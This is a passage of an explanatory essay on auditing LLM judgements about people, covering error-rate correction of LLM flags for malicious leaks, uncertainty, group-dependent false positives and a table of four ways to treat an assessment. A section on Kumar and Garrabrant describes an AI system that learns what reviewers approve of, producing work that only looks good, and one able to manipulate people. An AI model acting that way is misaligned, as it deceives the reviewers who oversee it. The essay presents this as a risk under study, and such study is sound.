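Suppose an LLM flags 205 of 1,000 leaks as malicious. In a sample that investigators checked, it flagged 80% of the malicious leaks and 10% of the honest ones. The corrected share of malicious leaks is (0.205 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 15%. So about 150 leaks were malicious, and the LLM flagged 120 of them along with 85 honest ones. The correction does not show which of the 205 are honest, so it gives the company no grounds to act against any particular employee.

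The corrected figure can also be very uncertain. If investigators measured the false-positive rate on only 100 honest employees, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. Across that range, the corrected share would fall from about 20% to 6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting a confidence interval with every corrected estimate and describes how to narrow that interval by choosing which cases people check.

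A weak judge makes the result less reliable, because the formula divides by the difference between the judge's two rates. If the judge flags 40% of malicious cases and 30% of honest ones, a one-percentage-point error in the share flagged becomes a ten-point error in the result. If the two rates are equal, the flags contain no information and the formula fails.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates to compare AI models that the judge treats differently. The same problem arises with groups of people. Suppose 15% of leaks are malicious in each of two groups, and the LLM correctly flags 80% of those. It also wrongly flags 10% of honest leaks in the first group and 15% in the second, perhaps because the second group's members write in a dialect. In total, it will flag 20.5% of leaks in the first group and 24.75% in the second. If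 the company corrects both figures using the 10% rate, it will estimate that 15% of leaks in the first group and 21% in the second are malicious, so the correction widens a false gap from about four percentage points to six.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true share and the judge's error rates together, using a small set of cases labelled by people and a much larger set labelled only by the judge. The method keeps the error rates within limits derived from the human-labelled cases. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods, and a version with separate error rates for different levels of the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. If the limits are wrong, they bias the result. Every version still requires people to check a random sample, including cases the system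 did not flag.

### Doing without a model of people

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that researchers should put more effort into designing future AI systems with general intelligence that do not model people. They imagine a system that designs a city's transport network. If the system has no model of human judgement, a network that looks good to a reviewer probably is good, but if it has learned what reviewers approve of, it may have found one that only looks good. They compare this with a student who practises on past tests, which makes her score a poorer guide to what she knows.

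They also argue that programming errors are more dangerous in a system that models people. A reversed sign could make the system pursue what people most want to avoid, and knowing how people err would make it better at manipulating them.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge drawbacks to building AI systems without models of people, and they do not present their case for doing so as decisive. Without such a model, it is hard to specify what a useful system should do, and systems that have one may perform better. Avoiding such a model entirely may also be impossible, since even the transport problem contains information about the people who will travel. Human supervision could make a system safer, but it also teaches the system about its supervisors.

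A reviewer auditing an LLM's assessments of people needs a standard the LLM was not trained to satisfy, such as whether borrowers later repaid their loans, because LLMs and human readers tend to make the same errors about people.

An organisation can also change a decision so that it no longer depends on anyone's motives. An email program can require confirmation before sending a customer list outside the company. A lender can send a reminder to everyone who misses a payment, without deciding who forgot and who was unwilling to pay. In the invented figures for 1,000 borrowers, 59 missed a payment, and about 22 of them would pay after a reminder.

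### Four ways to treat an assessment

If the decision still requires an assessment, the auditor can choose among four treatments. The default is not to use the assessment, and each of the other three requires evidence.

| Treatment | Evidence it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | On a random sample of similar cases with known outcomes, the error rates are low enough for the harm at stake, in each group separately. Plausible changes to the assumptions leave the decision the same. | Choosing which borrowers to phone before their bill is due |
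| Use with correction | The error has a stable size and direction. Someone measured it on one set of cases and confirmed the correction on another. | Adjusting estimates of question difficulty that are all one point too low |
| Use only to prompt human review | The system picks out cases worth checking better than a simple rule does. Reviewers have other evidence, enough time and the power to overrule it. | Checking the email log after a leak |
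| Do not use | None. This applies when the evidence for the other three is missing, or when a simpler method works as well. | Inferring dishonesty from one missed payment |

The evidence has to match the kind of claim. A corrected rate can justify a report on how common malicious leaks are, but not a verdict on one employee. Similarly, a lender can base a loan decision on a good forecast of repayment, but the forecast doesn't justify calling the applicant dishonest. Reliable outcomes for checking claims about motives are so scarce that an auditor can usually approve using those claims only to prompt a review.

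The more harm a false flag could do, the more evidence of accuracy the auditor should require. If a system wrongly flags none of 150 honest employees in a test, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true false-positive rate is below 2%. That may be good enough for checking email logs. But in the earlier example of the leaked list, which had 4,950 honest employees, a rate of 2% would mean 99 wrongful suspensions. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 honest cases with no false flags.

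The auditor should test human review separately. Reviewers should record a judgement based on the file before they see the system's verdict, since otherwise they may adopt it. They should also receive a random sample of unflagged cases, without knowing which those are. If they almost never overrule the system in cases where it later turns out to be wrong, the review is not working, and the auditor should treat the system as if it decided alone.

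An approval should apply to one version of the system, one purpose and one population, because a new model, a new prompt or a change in how people respond to the system can invalidate the error rates.

If a lender stops using a system, someone still has to decide who gets a loan. Loan officers make mistakes too, so the auditor should test them on the same files as the system. Suppose the officers wrongly reject 12% of reliable borrowers and the system wrongly rejects 8%. Returning every decision to the officers would then harm more people, unless they make up the difference by asking borrowers questions and correcting mistakes on appeal.
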